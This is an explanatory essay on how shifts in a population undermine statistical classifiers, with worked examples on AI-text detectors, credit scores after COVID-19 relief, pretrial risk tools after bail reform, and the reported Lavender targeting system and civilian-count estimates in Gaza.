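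Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate who gains and who loses when letters carry no information. They fitted an economic model to the market before ChatGPT, then removed the letters from it. In the simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tend to charge more and find it harder to compete on price alone.

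Nobody has observed changes of this size in the actual market. Cui and colleagues found that the shares of jobs filled and completed stayed stable after the launch, as did the winning bids. The stable shares are compatible with the simulation, in which the overall hiring rate fell by only 1.5%, because they don't show which workers employers chose. The stable bids fit less well, although letters had lost only part of their value by then. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. These scores may be a poor substitute for the letters, because in Galdin and Silbert's model the characteristics employers can observe, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

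### What counts as AI-written

AI-text detectors classify texts as human-written or AI-written. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and others learn from labelled examples. The label describes how someone produced the text, and many texts now fall between the two classes because people used AI to correct, translate or rephrase what they had written.

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers disagree about what they are trying to detect. One definition covers any text that a machine has produced, modified or extended, which would include a student's own essay after an AI tool has corrected its grammar. Others cover only text that a model has generated.

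The same detector result can count as an error or a success, depending on how AI text is defined. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, collected 400 Arabic articles published in 2020 or earlier and had language models polish them at several strengths. Originality.AI, a commercial detector, classified 92% of the original articles as human-written. After the lightest polishing by either Mistral or Gemma 3, it classified only 12% as human-written. The researchers count the polished articles as human-written, so they report a false-positive rate of 88%. Under the broader definition, which counts polished articles as AI text, the same 88% would be the detector's sensitivity.

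### Changes in how people write

People may also adopt the style of language models without using them to write. Speech provides the clearest evidence, because it is hard to tell from a written text whether the author has picked up a model's habits or used the model. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analyses more than a million hours of recorded speech and reports that words favoured by ChatGPT became more common after its release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds that such words became more common in unscripted speech, but the increase was moderate and affected only some of them. Models may have amplified trends that had already started.

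*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds that 13% of about 72,000 words in scientific writing changed significantly in frequency after ChatGPT's release. Some of these changes reflect new research topics. To isolate the change in style, the researchers compared older texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. The words that changed in frequency in the paraphrases overlapped with those that had changed in the published literature, and nearly all the shared words were general vocabulary, not technical terms.

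Writing does not simply converge on a model's style. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction since 1982. The prose became denser and harder to read, but this shift began before ChatGPT was available, and vocabulary became more varied. Words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then became rarer. Kosch and colleagues cite evidence that the use of several such words fell sharply in other writing once people knew them as signs of AI, so a detector that relies on a fixed word list can soon be out of date.

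### Detectors before and after ChatGPT

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from a professional editing service. Each pair consists of a text by a non-native English speaker and a human editor's revision of it. The service allowed its editors to use AI to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite. About 105,000 pairs date from 2018–2022, which the researchers treated as the period before ChatGPT. The other 31,000 or so date from 2023–2025.

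The table gives the false-positive rates of six detectors on the original texts, and the change in percentage points after editing.

| Detector | Originals, 2018–2022 | Originals, 2023–2025 | Effect of editing, 2018–2022 | Effect of editing, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 96.4% | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 76.6% | −5.6 | −1.5 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 25.8% | +5.4 | +1.6 |
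| MAGE | 21.9% | 10.1% | −13.0 | −3.1 |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 22.1% | +6.9 | +2.0 |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The differences between detectors are much larger than the differences between periods, but they depend partly on the researchers' decision to convert every detector's output to a common scale and flag everything above 0.5. Four other detectors, which use simple word statistics, flagged at least 99.6% of the originals in both periods, and a different threshold would have changed those figures. Comparisons over time are more informative than comparisons between detectors because the threshold stayed the same.

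RoBERTa's rate rose by 3.7 percentage points while MAGE's fell by 11.8, so the detectors give conflicting results on whether the newer texts look more like AI. More polished originals could explain both changes, since human editing also raised RoBERTa's rate and lowered MAGE's. Editing made less difference in the later period, as one would expect if the originals needed less of it. RADAR does not fit this pattern, because editing lowered its rate but its rate on the newer originals was no lower.

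The study cannot show who did the polishing. Park and colleagues assumed that the later originals were human-written but did not verify this. Some authors may have run their drafts through ChatGPT before sending them to the service. If so, some of the apparent false positives are correct under the broader definition. The mix of customers and documents may also have changed.

### Contaminated reference sets

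A detector's measured false positive rate can be too high if some of the test texts labelled human were written by AI. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human texts and 90% of AI texts. An evaluator tests it on 1,000 recent texts labelled human, but 100 of them are AI-written. The detector flags 9 of the 900 human texts and 90 of the 100 AI texts. The evaluator counts all 99 as false positives and reports a rate of 9.9%, although 90 of them were correctly flagged.

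If c is the share of AI texts in the "human" set, then

apparent false-positive rate = (1 − c) × true false-positive rate + c × sensitivity

Contamination therefore makes more sensitive detectors look worse. A detector that also flagged 1% of human texts, but only 50% of AI texts, would have an apparent false positive rate of 5.9%, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it was safer to use.

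The evaluator cannot recover the true rate without knowing c. For a detector with 90% sensitivity, an apparent rate of 9.9% could mean a true rate of 1% with 10% contamination, 5.7% with 5% contamination, or 9.9% with none. Even if the set is clean, the evaluator cannot tell from this figure whether the detector was always this inaccurate or human writing has changed since its validation.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports severe contamination in an evaluation set prepared from DetectRL, a benchmark for detectors: 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contained machine text. The mistake occurred when someone divided the data into subsets, and the researchers confirmed it by matching the records to the original corpus. The detector in the example would appear to have a false-positive rate of 31% on that set.

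For texts gathered from the web, there is usually no such original to check. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages and 33% of English-only pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. If an evaluator collected English pages that month and labelled them all as human, the resulting dataset could therefore have been about as contaminated as the faulty DetectRL set.

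### What texts from before 2022 can settle

Few people used language models to write before 2022, so texts from before then largely avoid this problem, and almost any flag on them is a false positive. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of an openly available detector from the company Pangram so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a benchmark, then tested it on web pages collected from 2019 to 2021. It flagged 4.5% of the pages only in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. The flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

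To check that the flagged pages were not early AI text, the researchers ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged. The open detector therefore makes far more errors on web pages than on benchmark texts, even without any change in how people write. Pangram's result also shows that high error rates on such pages are not inevitable. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram's detector nor a competitor, GPTZero, flagged any of 200 human texts from a benchmark, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

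Old human texts can't be used to measure sensitivity. That requires texts known to be AI-written, and collections of these become outdated as new models appear. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which Binoculars had an AUC of 0.55 on text from the model Claude, barely better than chance, but at least 0.88 on text from several other models.

Nor can old texts show how often a detector flags what people write today. This matters for estimates of how much AI text is in circulation, which researchers can calculate as

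share of AI text = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 75% flagged 5% of pages before 2022 and flags 30% now. If its false-positive rate is still 5%, 36% of current pages are AI-written. If human writing has become more like AI writing and the false-positive rate is now 10%, the share is 31%. Visokay and colleagues allow for such shifts in their statistical model, but nobody can tell from the old pages how large the shifts have been.

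Researchers can obtain current texts with reliable labels by recruiting people to write without AI. Visokay and colleagues used a collection called AITDNA, which includes 95 such texts and 258 that people wrote with current models. AITDNA consists of English essays and scientific texts, so error rates measured on it may not apply to web pages or fiction.

Even a current and accurate false-positive rate does not give the probability that a flagged text is AI-written, because that probability also depends on the base rate of AI-written texts. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the review had not concluded when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

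## When laws and relief programmes change the population

Governments can also change a population by passing a law or giving people money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US unemployment rose to 14.8% in April 2020, yet credit scores went up. Many borrowers had more money than usual, and a new law had changed what lenders recorded about them. A score that rises because someone has paid off debt means something different from one that rises because missed payments no longer appear.

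### How relief affected credit scores

Most research on the period uses the Equifax Risk Score, which predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on a payment in the next 24 months. A higher score means lower risk, and scores below 620 are called subprime. The main inputs are payment history, loan balances and credit card utilisation, which is the share of a card's limit in use.

The CARES Act of March 2020 let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause their payments (called forbearance) and automatically paused federal student loans. If a borrower had been up to date before the pause, the lender had to keep reporting the loan as current. Lenders also began to report some overdue loans as current.

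Relief therefore affected the scores in three ways. Stimulus payments and unemployment benefits gave people money to pay down debts. The reporting rule changed the inputs to the score without changing the borrower. A paused loan could not become delinquent, which changed the outcome the score predicts.

Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a score of 550 and another 1,000 have a score of 650. Within two years, 40% of the first group and 15% of the second will fall 90 days behind. The table shows the recorded outcomes at 650 under each effect.

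| Effect of relief | Borrowers at 650 | Recorded delinquency at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 15% |
| 500 people at 550 pay down debt, rise to 650 and become as safe as others there | 1,500 | 15% |
| 500 people at 550 rise to 650 through reporting alone | 1,500 | 23% |
| Pauses keep three in five delinquencies out of the records | 1,000 | 6% |
| Reporting and pauses together | 1,500 | 9% |

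Paying down debt produces a covariate shift, and the score remains correct. The reporting rule produces a concept shift much like the one caused by gaming in the loan threshold example, although here the borrowers did not cause it. While the reporting rule and payment pauses are both in effect, the recorded delinquency rate is 9%, so the score appears to overestimate risk. Once payments resume, the rate will be 23%. A lender that recalibrated during the pause would move its estimates in the wrong direction.

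### The dispute over what raised scores in 2020

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Board and the Boston Fed disagreed about the main cause. Both teams used the New York Fed's Consumer Credit Panel, a 5% sample of anonymised Equifax credit reports.

Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) studied individual borrowers for the Board in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*. The share with subprime scores had been falling since the 2008 financial crisis, and it fell faster after March 2020. They attribute most of this acceleration to forbearance. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers, delinquency fell on every kind of loan, but most on mortgages and student loans, where the law required forbearance. On car loans and credit cards, where forbearance was voluntary, delinquency rose slightly later in the year, possibly because some lenders were ending their programmes. They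 infer the effect of forbearance from these patterns and do not estimate how many points it added to scores. They also think lower card utilisation probably contributed.

In a Boston Fed study, *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) found that the average household score rose by about seven points from 712 between March and September 2020. In the second quarter, changes in credit card debt explained 20–25% of the variation in score changes across households, while changes in mortgages, car loans and consumer finance loans explained 2–5% each. A fall of 10 percentage points in card utilisation went with a rise of 9 points in the score. By the authors' rough calculation, lower utilisation accounts for about 30% of the rise among the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40–45% among the rest.

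To estimate the effect of forbearance, they compared households that stopped paying their mortgages in 2019 with those that stopped in 2020 under the law's protection. Missing the first quarter of payments lowered credit scores by 11 to 14 points in 2019 but by only about one point in 2020. However, households that were in mortgage forbearance and not paying made up less than 2% of the sample. If each had lost 13 points, the average score would still have risen by 4.14 points between March and June, instead of 4.4.

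One team examined how many people had scores below 620, and the other examined the average score of households, using the two highest scores in each. They also counted forbearance differently. Kowalik and colleagues left out student loans, and their mortgage test covered only households that had been up to date on their mortgages, so it measured the points that forbearance saved people from losing but not the points people gained when lenders started reporting their overdue loans as current.

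Those gains could be large. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, follows people who had been delinquent on student loans in 2019 but had not defaulted. Their median score rose from 501 to 575 during 2020, after the government marked their loans as current. If 2% of all people gained 74 points, the average score would rise by about 1.5 points, several times the 0.26 points in the Boston calculation. But a score of 575 is still subprime, so more than half of this group did not help reduce the subprime share that the Board's researchers were trying to explain.

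In the Boston estimates, lower credit card utilisation explains less than half of the rise at every score level. Forbearance may have caused some of the fall in utilisation, since a household that skips a mortgage payment has more money to pay its card bill.

The New York Fed's *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021) reports that mortgage holders who took forbearance gained 14 points on average in the year from March 2020, compared with 7 for those who did not. Forbearance may not have caused the larger gain, because people with low scores were more likely to take it and low scores rose most in general. Kowalik and colleagues compared households that started in the same quarter of the score distribution and had all been paying their mortgages. Those that stopped paying under forbearance gained slightly less than those that kept paying, by 4.8 points in the lowest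 quarter and 1.5 in the highest.

The gap between 14 and 7 points therefore probably reflects both who took forbearance and the change in how lenders reported overdue loans. Liberty Street Economics' *Keeping Borrowers Current in a Pandemic* (2021) reports that 4.2% of all mortgages were in forbearance in March 2021, compared with nearly 40% of those that had been delinquent before the pandemic. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) notes that about 8% of borrowers were already behind when they entered forbearance, and that lenders then reported the vast majority as current.

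### Whether scores still predicted default

If a recession doubled the default rate at every score, the score would still rank borrowers correctly, and a lender could keep using it after updating the expected default rate for each score.

The reporting rule creates a harder problem. In the earlier example, 500 risky borrowers move up to a score of 650 without becoming safer. Once payments resume, delinquency is still higher at 550 (40%) than at 650 (23%). But the AUC has dropped from 0.66 to 0.58 because the score no longer separates those 500 people from the safer borrowers at 650. If the lender updates its estimate for everyone at 650 to 23%, it will be right on average, but it will charge the 1,000 safer borrowers too much and the 500 riskier ones too little. To separate the two groups, the lender needs another input, such as whether a person has a paused loan.

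While loans were paused, their outcomes could not show whether scores had become less accurate. In March 2021, 0.9% of mortgage borrowers were seriously delinquent, compared with about 1.3% before the pandemic. Another 2.9% were in forbearance and not paying. Liberty Street Economics made a simple projection of the risk by assuming that all of them would become seriously delinquent when forbearance ended, which would raise the rate to 3.8%.

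In *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings*, Kowalik told the Boston Fed that card use and credit scores were related in the same way as before the pandemic. This is evidence about how the score responds to its inputs, but a fixed formula would respond the same way even if its scores had stopped predicting default.

A 2023 St. Louis Fed essay, *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, gives more direct evidence. It examines people whose scores were below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, card delinquency in this group followed much the same pattern as in the whole population. Afterwards, the gap between the two widened and stayed wider. This suggests people whose scores rose during the pandemic were less financially secure than people who had made similar gains before. The essay calls the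 evidence suggestive, and it does not compare people with identical scores before and after the pandemic, which would be a better test.

Lenders may also have caused some of the later delinquency by acting on the higher scores. They were cautious at first, and Goodman and colleagues found that the success rate of low-scoring credit applicants plunged early in the pandemic and stayed low. But over a longer period, people whose scores improved got more credit. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Consumer Credit Score Dynamics During the COVID-19 Pandemic and the Great Recession*, found that among people who had scores of 620–719 in early 2020, card limits had risen by early 2023 by an average of $8,193 for those who had moved above that range and $5,269 for those who remained in it. New York Fed researchers also found that people in the lowest-income neighbourhoods received a larger share of new cards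 early in the pandemic, and that these accounts later did worse, according to EconoTimes' *New York Fed links wider credit card distress gap to pandemic lending* (2026). A borrower who defaults after getting a higher limit may have had an inflated score, or may have borrowed more than they would have with the old limit.

The national delinquency rate cannot show whether a credit score is accurate. In the first quarter of 2026, 13.12% of card balances were at least 90 days late (ABC7 San Francisco, *Credit card delinquencies at their highest level in 15 years*, 2026). By the third quarter, fewer card balances were becoming seriously delinquent, and troubled household debt as a whole was in line with conditions before the pandemic (Derby, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, 2026). Either trend could occur with an accurate or inaccurate score, because overall delinquency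 also depends on incomes, prices and how many risky borrowers have cards.

### When student loan delinquencies reappeared

Student loans provide clearer evidence of the reporting effect, because the protection ended on a known date. The pause on federal student loan payments lasted until September 2023, and for another year servicers did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus. Liberty Street Economics estimates that by the end of that extra year, 9.7 million people were more than 30 days behind on loans that made up 15.6% of all student debt, although the delinquency rate in credit reports was below 1%. A separate programme, Fresh Start, had marked defaulted loans as current in late 2022. Among people who had been in default in 2019, it raised the median credit score from 564 to 608.

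Student loan delinquencies reappeared on credit reports in the first quarter of 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) gives the average change in credit score for people with a newly reported delinquency.

| Score at the end of 2024 | People newly delinquent | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
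| 620–719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 and above | 0.4 million | −177 |

More than 2.2 million people lost over 100 points from their credit scores, and more than a million of them lost at least 150. Their finances may not have worsened in that quarter, since many had stopped paying earlier, when missed payments were not being reported. Their scores fell because the missed payments now appeared on their records. Until then, a lender would have seen 2.4 million of these people as near-prime or better.

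The fall does not show that the new scores are accurate. A scoring formula reflects what a missed student loan payment indicated in the data its developers used. After a break of several years, a missed payment may be weaker evidence of trouble with other debts, for instance if some borrowers did not realise that their payments had restarted. Researchers could test this by checking whether people whose scores fell to 580 later default on other loans as often as people who scored 580 before the pandemic.

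About a million borrowers defaulted on federal student loans in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics. But litigation had put borrowers in the SAVE repayment plan into forbearance, and very few of them had started paying again, so most of their outcomes are still missing. Anyone who validates a credit score on data from this period will therefore combine people who could default on their student loans with people who could not.

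### Pretrial risk tools after bail reform

A new policy can also make predictions too pessimistic. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts use a risk tool that adds up points for characteristics such as age and previously missed court dates. The total determines the defendant's risk level, and the developers have calculated how often past defendants at each level missed court or were arrested again.

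*Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) argues that these tools overestimate risk in places that have reformed bail since the developers collected their data. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" and give two main reasons why reform should lower risk.

The first is that many people miss court because they forget the date or cannot leave work, and reformed systems help them attend. In a New York City experiment, simple text reminders reduced missed appearances by 21%, and more informative ones by 26%. The second is that replacing money bail keeps more people out of jail, and pretrial detention seems to increase later offending. Koepke and Robinson cite a study of defendants in Harris County, Texas, who were assigned the lowest bail, $500. It estimated that releasing them outright would have freed 40,000 more people before trial over about five years and led to 1,600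 fewer felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours.

If reform has changed the relation between a defendant's characteristics and the outcome, reweighting old cases to match today's defendants would not correct the tool. Reform could also raise the observed rate of the outcome, because developers have outcomes only for released defendants (a case of selective labels), and a reformed court may release riskier people whom judges used to detain.

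Koepke and Robinson compare projected and observed rates for two tools. The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) was developed with data from ten counties and used in Denver and Mesa counties. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is based on nearly 750,000 cases from more than 300 jurisdictions. The table shows the rates for the lowest and highest risk levels, with CPAT's observed rates from 2014.

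| Tool and outcome | Lowest level, projected | Lowest level, observed | Highest level, projected | Highest level, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPAT, missed court, Denver | 5% | 5% | 49% | 23% |
| CPAT, missed court, Mesa | 5% | 7% | 49% | 15% |
| CPAT, new offence, Denver | 9% | 4% | 42% | 20% |
| CPAT, new offence, Mesa | 9% | 11% | 42% | 28% |
| PSA, missed court | 10% | 12% | 40% | 30% |
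| PSA, new criminal activity | 10% | 9% | 55% | 52% |

In all six comparisons, the observed rate rose with each risk level, so the tools still ranked the groups correctly. But most of the projected rates for the highest levels were far too high. A Denver judge who relied on the published figure would have expected about half of the highest-risk defendants to miss court, when fewer than a quarter did.

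This supports the claim that the tools overestimated risk, at least for missed court dates at the higher levels. The evidence that bail reform caused the overestimates is weaker. The PSA's projections for new criminal activity were close to the observed rates, and at the fourth of its six levels the projected rate was 30% and the observed rate was 34%. Reminders might reduce missed court dates without affecting crime, which would explain why the PSA's projections were more accurate for crime. Reminders would not explain the Denver results, where new offences were less than half the projected rate at every level.

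Colorado's reform became law in May 2013, but CPAT already fitted Denver poorly in 2012. The developers had expected 8% of defendants to be in the highest risk level, but 22% were in Denver. Koepke and Robinson do not have Denver's outcomes by risk level from before the reform, so they cannot show that the rates fell when the law changed. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of defendants in the highest level who missed court rose from 20% to 23%.

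The drop is also larger than reminders alone would probably have caused. The better messages in New York reduced missed appearances by 26%, and a reduction of that size would have lowered the rate in the highest level from 49% to about 36%. Other reforms, differences between counties or errors in the original tool may account for the rest.

The rates of missed court appearances in Mesa and in the PSA data fit the last explanation fairly well. The rates were slightly higher than projected at the lowest level and much lower at the highest, whereas a reform that helped everyone should lower them at both levels. A tool fitted too closely to its training data exaggerates the differences between people, so its projections are too low for the safest group and too high for the riskiest. This would be model error that was present before any reform.

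An inflated prediction can also affect the outcome, because it may lead a judge to impose a curfew or frequent check-ins. Koepke and Robinson cite studies in which such conditions made low-risk defendants more likely to fail. In New Jersey, 18.1% of defendants were detained in 2017, compared with an expected 5.1%. Overestimated risk could explain the difference, but so could more serious charges or stricter judges. Koepke and Robinson knew of no published outcomes by risk level that would help distinguish these explanations.

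They recommend that courts use recent local data and keep comparing predictions with outcomes. Because the risk levels were still in the right order, a court could start by replacing the published rate for each level with the rate among its own recent defendants. This would correct the average predictions even if nobody knew why the old ones were wrong. However, the new rates would apply only to the kinds of defendants the court had been releasing, under the conditions it had been imposing.

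## When war changes the population

War can alter a classifier's inputs within days, as people flee their homes, lose their phones or die. It can also end the checks that would show whether the classifier is still accurate. Both reportedly happened with Lavender, a system the Israeli military is said to have used to rate people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers who worked with it put its accuracy at 90%.

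### The reported 90%

The figure comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, told him about the system. They said it rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns the characteristics of known militants and looks for them in the rest of the population. People choose the rating above which someone becomes a potential target.

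According to these officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's selections without examining the intelligence behind them. Since the sample contained only flagged people, the 90% figure measures precision, not overall accuracy.

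The military rejects this account. In the statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts must verify each target independently. The statement contains no accuracy figure.

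Other evidence supports parts of both accounts. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, cites 16 soldiers and officials who described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, including a database code-named Lavender. That fits the military's description. But three officers said some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The military replied that this was not its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

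Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology, but that is an inference. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the military's systems.

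### What the figure leaves out

Precision does not show how many militants a system misses. Suppose a list of 10,000 people contains 9,000 militants. If there are 12,000 militants in the population, the list includes 75% of them, and if there are 36,000, it includes 25%. To learn how many the system misses, checkers would also have to examine people below the threshold, and the officers did not describe any such check.

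The training data could not have filled this gap if Lavender worked like the tool in the presentation. That tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model learns from a group of known positives and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The larger group contains undiscovered militants as well as civilians, so when the model flags someone from it, nobody can tell from the data whether the flag is correct.

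The meaning of the 90% also depends on who counts as a militant. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, and its government employed police and civil defence workers. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If 90 of every 100 people flagged were counted as correct, but 15 of those 90 were police or civil defence workers, precision would be 90% under the broad definition and 75% under the narrow one. The article does not report which definition the checkers used.

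It also does not report what evidence they had. If they relied on the same phone records as the system, they could have repeated its mistakes. Suppose they recognised every militant in the sample but wrongly confirmed half of the civilians as militants. A true precision of 80% would then appear as 90%.

Chance adds some uncertainty too. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% margin of error is

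1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points either way. This covers only the luck of the draw. A larger sample would narrow it without correcting a loose definition or a mistaken checker.

The precision of the list is the share of people on it who are militants, which can differ from the share of the dead who were militants. One officer gave the example of a strike on a home with one Hamas operative and ten civilians inside. If all of them die, the system has identified its target correctly, but 91% of the dead are civilians. For the same reason, Lavender's precision can't be calculated from +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, whose headline figure covers everyone the Israeli offensive killed.

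Some critics object to more than the error rate. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

### How the war altered the inputs

Even if the 90% figure was right in October 2023, it may not have stayed right for long. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 listed characteristics that could raise a person's rating in such a system, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Outsiders do not know whether Lavender used these characteristics or how much weight they had.

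If the classifier used features such as frequent changes of address to identify militants, the war would have made some of them much less informative. Suppose that in peacetime 20% of militants and 2% of other people change address often, so the habit is ten times as common among militants. If bombing and evacuation orders raise the shares to 90% and 85%, the habit would barely help distinguish militants from other people. A model trained on peacetime data would still raise the rating of everyone who had fled. The weaker link between moving and being a militant is a concept shift, and it would put more civilians above the same threshold.

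The officers' examples mostly concern phones. One told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, gave them to friends or wives, or lost them. Another said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. According to the officers, the only check on junior targets before a strike on a home was whether the target was male, which could not catch this kind of error. The military's statement contradicts their account of the checks. Six officers told Kingsley that the databases sometimes contained outdated information.

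By April 2024 the war had displaced almost everyone in Gaza and damaged or destroyed most homes. Sources told +972 Magazine this impaired the intelligence databases and the programs that linked people to houses.

Strikes also change the population, and where the army chooses its targets from the system's list, the system's own ratings affect who is killed. Suppose 96% of the 5,000 highest-rated people on a list are correctly identified and 84% of the next 5,000 are, giving an overall precision of 90%. If the army attacks the highest-rated people first, the precision of the remaining list falls towards 84%, even though the threshold and the meaning of the ratings have not changed. According to the internal database, the military believed by May 2025 that it had killed about 8,900 militants. The number of them that Lavender had flagged is unknown. New recruits would increase the number of militants,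 and one officer expected the bereavement of so many families to make recruitment much easier for Hamas.

Follow-up checks might have revealed some of these changes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target had died and how many civilians had died. The officers told +972 Magazine that the army dropped this procedure for junior targets marked by AI, and that they often did not know whether the target was dead. Such checks could have exposed cases in which a phone or an address had led to the wrong person, though they would not have settled who was a militant.

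### Counting phones to see who had left

The military also used phone data to estimate how many civilians were still in an area. Kingsley describes the method, drawing on interviews with 17 soldiers and officials. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks, and used signals at phone masts to estimate how many phones were working in each. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that the residents of each building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. If half of a neighbourhood seemed to have gone, a house with ten pre-war residents was counted as holding five.

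The weakness is that a phone can go silent when its owner has not left:

share of phones still active = share of residents still present × share of their phones still working

If half of the phones are active, half of the residents may have left, or everyone may still be there with half of the phones out of power. Before the war nearly all phones worked, so the method could have passed a peacetime test. During the war Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, the only power station stopped running, and the fighting damaged the phone network. The share of residents still there and the share of phones still working were therefore both falling, and a count of active phones cannot separate them.

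Even a correct average for a sector can be badly wrong for a single house, because people shelter together. Suppose ten houses have ten residents each. Half of the people leave, and the other 50 gather in two of the houses. The method would estimate five people in every house, but two houses would hold 25 each and eight would be empty. One of +972 Magazine's sources recalled a strike on a house where several families were hiding without the officers' knowledge.

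The pre-war numbers may also have been wrong. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from the system in the source code of an Israeli military website, and the population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census, and that it is unclear how the model treats children and others who do not carry phones.

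Estimates also went out of date before the bombs fell. In one case in November 2023, officers had last checked on a money changer seven hours before the strike. He had left by the time of the strike, which killed two women.

From that month on, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy, according to two US officials. But 11 Israeli officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, which made it almost impossible to measure how far off the estimates were. The military did not address the model in its reply to the New York Times. In its statement on Lavender, it said that it uses various methods to assess expected civilian harm. Just Security expects the military to argue that a rough estimate was better than none in the first weeks. But it thinks that drones could often have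 observed a building directly, and that counts after strikes could have improved the model.

### A lower threshold or a changed population

A list can also become less accurate because its operators lengthen it. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army lowered its threshold for attacking on days without enough highly rated targets. The officer added that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the system then began to select civil defence workers and police officers.

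If the longest list was as accurate as the early sample, a 10% error rate across all 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes. But the longest list was probably less accurate, because a lower threshold usually adds people about whom the evidence is weaker.

The effects of a lower threshold and a changed population can look similar. In an invented example, a list of 10,000 entries, each a person identified by a phone, is 90% correct. If the operators lower the threshold and add another 10,000 entries that are 60% correct, the whole list becomes 75% correct. If they leave the threshold alone but 15% of the phones of correctly flagged people pass to people who are not militants, the list becomes 76.5% correct.

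| | Entries | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Lower threshold | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 75% |
| Phones change hands | 10,000 | 7,650 | 2,350 | 76.5% |
| Both | 20,000 | 12,750 | 7,250 | 64% |

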